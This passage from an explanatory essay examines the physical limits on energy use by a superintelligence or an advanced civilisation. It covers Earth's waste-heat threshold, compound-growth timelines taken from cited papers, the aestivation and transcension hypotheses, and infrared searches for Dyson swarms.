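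All this shows that known physics would allow a superintelligence that wanted a star's energy to capture it, perhaps within a human lifetime, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence would want to.

### Waste heat on Earth

Anyone who wanted that much energy would have to use most of it somewhere other than Earth, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If machines released another 1% of that amount, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, Earth would have to radiate 1% more, and its temperature would rise by about a quarter of 1%:

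> 255 K × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 °C

The planet as a whole radiates at 255 kelvins (−18 °C). Its surface is warmer because of the greenhouse effect.

The 0.6 °C excludes feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and melting ice. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts is 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the surface by 3 °C, feedbacks included. In proportion, 2.4 watts per square metre would warm it by about 1.8 °C.

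Using energy directly warms the planet only if it adds heat that would not otherwise be there. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel add heat by releasing stored energy, and satellites would add it by collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down. A solar panel on the ground adds little, because it mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. The world's AI data centres could draw about a forty-thousandth of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts at the end of 2025, so their heat has no measurable effect on the planet's temperature, though it is a nuisance locally.

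How soon growing energy demand would reach the limit depends almost entirely on the growth rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from humanity's present use of 633 exajoules a year and calculates when it would reach several physical limits at assumed rates of compound growth. The table is based on the paper's figures, and its first row adds the 1% threshold, assuming that none of the energy comes from sunlight on the ground.

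| Limit | At 1% a year | At 3% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 410 years | 137 years | 27 years |
| Demand equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 910 years | 300 years | 61 years |
| Added heat brings Earth to the boiling point of water | 1,000 years | 330 years | 67 years |
| Fusion has used all the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 years | 680 years | 147 years |
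| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 years | 1,020 years | 204 years |
| Further growth would need travel faster than light | 4,360 years | 1,340 years | 237 years |

Gray, who searched for radio signals from other civilisations, also estimates that energy demand growing at 1% a year would take about 3,000 years to reach the Sun's output. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, but demand growing at 15% a year would reach the Sun's full output only 143 years after it reached Earth's share. Beyond the Sun, growth is limited by how fast a civilisation can spread. At 15% a year, it would have to expand at the speed of light once its territory reached 20 light years from home, and after that its energy supply could no longer grow exponentially.

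The 15% column describes a future that present trends don't support. Nachtrieb and Smith take the rate from the recent growth of data centres, then apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 exajoules. Starting from that figure instead would add about 40 years to every date in the column. Maintaining the rate for 100 years would multiply data centres' consumption about three million times. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow growth before then, including higher electricity prices, more efficient machines and a shortage of training data. One of the two researchers works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from a move into space.

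Their paper also measures the warming from 255 kelvins to the point where the surface boils, although the surface actually starts at about 288 kelvins. Correcting this would only reduce the 67 years to about 62. The 1% threshold matters more, because people would object to a hotter planet long before the sea boiled.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same kind of calculation to argue that energy needn't prevent very fast economic growth. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth. This looks too low, since their figure for energy use is twice Nachtrieb and Smith's and their figure for sunlight is a quarter as large. With Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use could grow about 8,600-fold. But it could grow that much only if the energy came from sunlight collected on the ground.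 An economy that ran on fusion and grew by 30% a year would reach the 1% threshold in 16 years.

A superintelligence that cared about people would therefore have a reason to keep its energy use on Earth modest or to put its machines in space. One that didn't care would have less reason to limit its energy use, although its machines would still need somewhere cool to release their heat.

### Waiting, shrinking and staying small

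Some writers think an advanced civilisation would have better things to do than expand its energy use. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that it might wait for a colder universe, where erasing a bit takes less energy. Empty space is now at about 3 kelvins, and as the universe expands it will cool towards a few times 10⁻³⁰ kelvins over more than a trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. On this view, called the aestivation hypothesis after the summer equivalent of hibernation, older civilisations may be dormant.

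Charles Bennett, who showed that computers can work reversibly, published a rebuttal with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel in 2019. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer and into something else, which Sandberg and his colleagues had assumed must be the cold background of space. But today's universe is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, and any of them can absorb one bit of disorder by losing one bit of the order it still has. That ratio will be the same in a trillion years. Until a civilisation has used up all such reserves, it therefore gains nothing by waiting.

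The rebuttal seems right, and it removes the main reason for waiting. Even if the hypothesis were correct, a civilisation that planned to compute in the far future would still want to secure matter and energy now, before stars burned the fuel and the expansion of space carried other galaxies out of reach.

John Smart proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations turn inwards, an idea he calls the transcension hypothesis. He sees a long trend towards smaller, denser and more efficient structures, from galaxies to brains to chips, and expects it to continue until civilisations live in something like a black hole. Nobody can check whether the trend would go that far. Small machines can also use a lot of power. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop, for example, would radiate about as much as the Sun.

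In 2006, Ćirković and Robert Bradbury suggested, less drastically, that advanced civilisations would be compact and devoted to efficient computing, more like city states than empires, and would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy. Moving from surroundings at 30 kelvins to surroundings at 10 kelvins would cut the minimum energy per erasure by two thirds. But we can't infer from this saving how much computing such a civilisation would want to do.

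A civilisation could also spread without using much energy. Centauri Dreams reports that Zoltán Galántai, of the Technical University of Budapest, thinks the expectation of vast energy use may come from a technologically young civilisation assuming that every future will extend its own present. A civilisation might drift from one icy body to the next and, over a very long time, settle much of the galaxy without ever using a planet's worth of power. Galántai would rank civilisations by the size of disaster they can survive, from a local one to the death of a nearby star. A superintelligence concerned mainly with its own survival might likewise care more about having machines in many places than about having a great deal of power in one.

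Pueyo observes that when an ecosystem reaches the limits of its environment, its production levels off or falls, but species that can process more information often replace the earlier ones. Intelligence can therefore increase on a constant supply of energy. Unlike an ecosystem, however, a superintelligence with self-copying machines might be able to control how much energy it gets.

All of these alternatives are weak as predictions about every civilisation, because if a thousand civilisations stay small and one expands, that one will end up with most of the energy. A prediction about a single superintelligence doesn't have this problem, since it only has to be right about that one.

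### Searches for other civilisations' waste heat

If many civilisations had surrounded their stars with machines, astronomers should be able to see the heat, because the machines would have to radiate away the energy they absorbed. A complete shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to radiate about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so it would glow in the infrared at about 360 °C. A shell that worked near room temperature would have to be about four and a half times as wide, and would radiate at longer infrared wavelengths.

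In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues, working on the Ĝ infrared survey, looked for this waste heat in about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE telescope. They found no galaxy in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared light was strong enough that the share could be above 50%. Dust heated by young stars also gives off infrared light, and it probably explains most or all of these cases.

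Project Hephaistos looked for swarms around individual stars in our galaxy. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported seven candidates among about five million stars, after ruling out known kinds of dusty star, blurred images and other false alarms. All seven were small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Later that year Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources very close to three of them. They suggested that distant galaxies full of hot dust lay behind these stars and supplied the extra infrared. Sharper radio images of one candidate, published in 2025, showed a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. Background galaxies could also account for the four candidates without such radio sources.

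Even a perfect search that found nothing would be weak evidence about whether advanced civilisations seek vast amounts of energy, because the simplest explanation is that no such civilisations exist within range. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that advanced civilisations seek vast amounts of energy, and 90% likely that none exists within range of the search. The search will then find nothing 90% of the time if civilisations do seek energy, and every time if they don't. After an empty search, the probability that they seek energy falls only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

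Real searches are much weaker than that. A civilisation that used 1% of its galaxy's starlight would use the output of about a billion Suns, and Griffith's survey would have missed it. Astronomers could also miss one that was too young for its heat to have reached us, or whose machines were too cold for WISE's detectors. Quieter civilisations would be even harder to find. Gray calculates that a broadcast in all directions would need about 10¹⁵ watts for today's searches to detect it from 1,000 light years away. Signalling one star at a time through a large antenna would need about 10⁸ watts, a tenth of a large power station's output.
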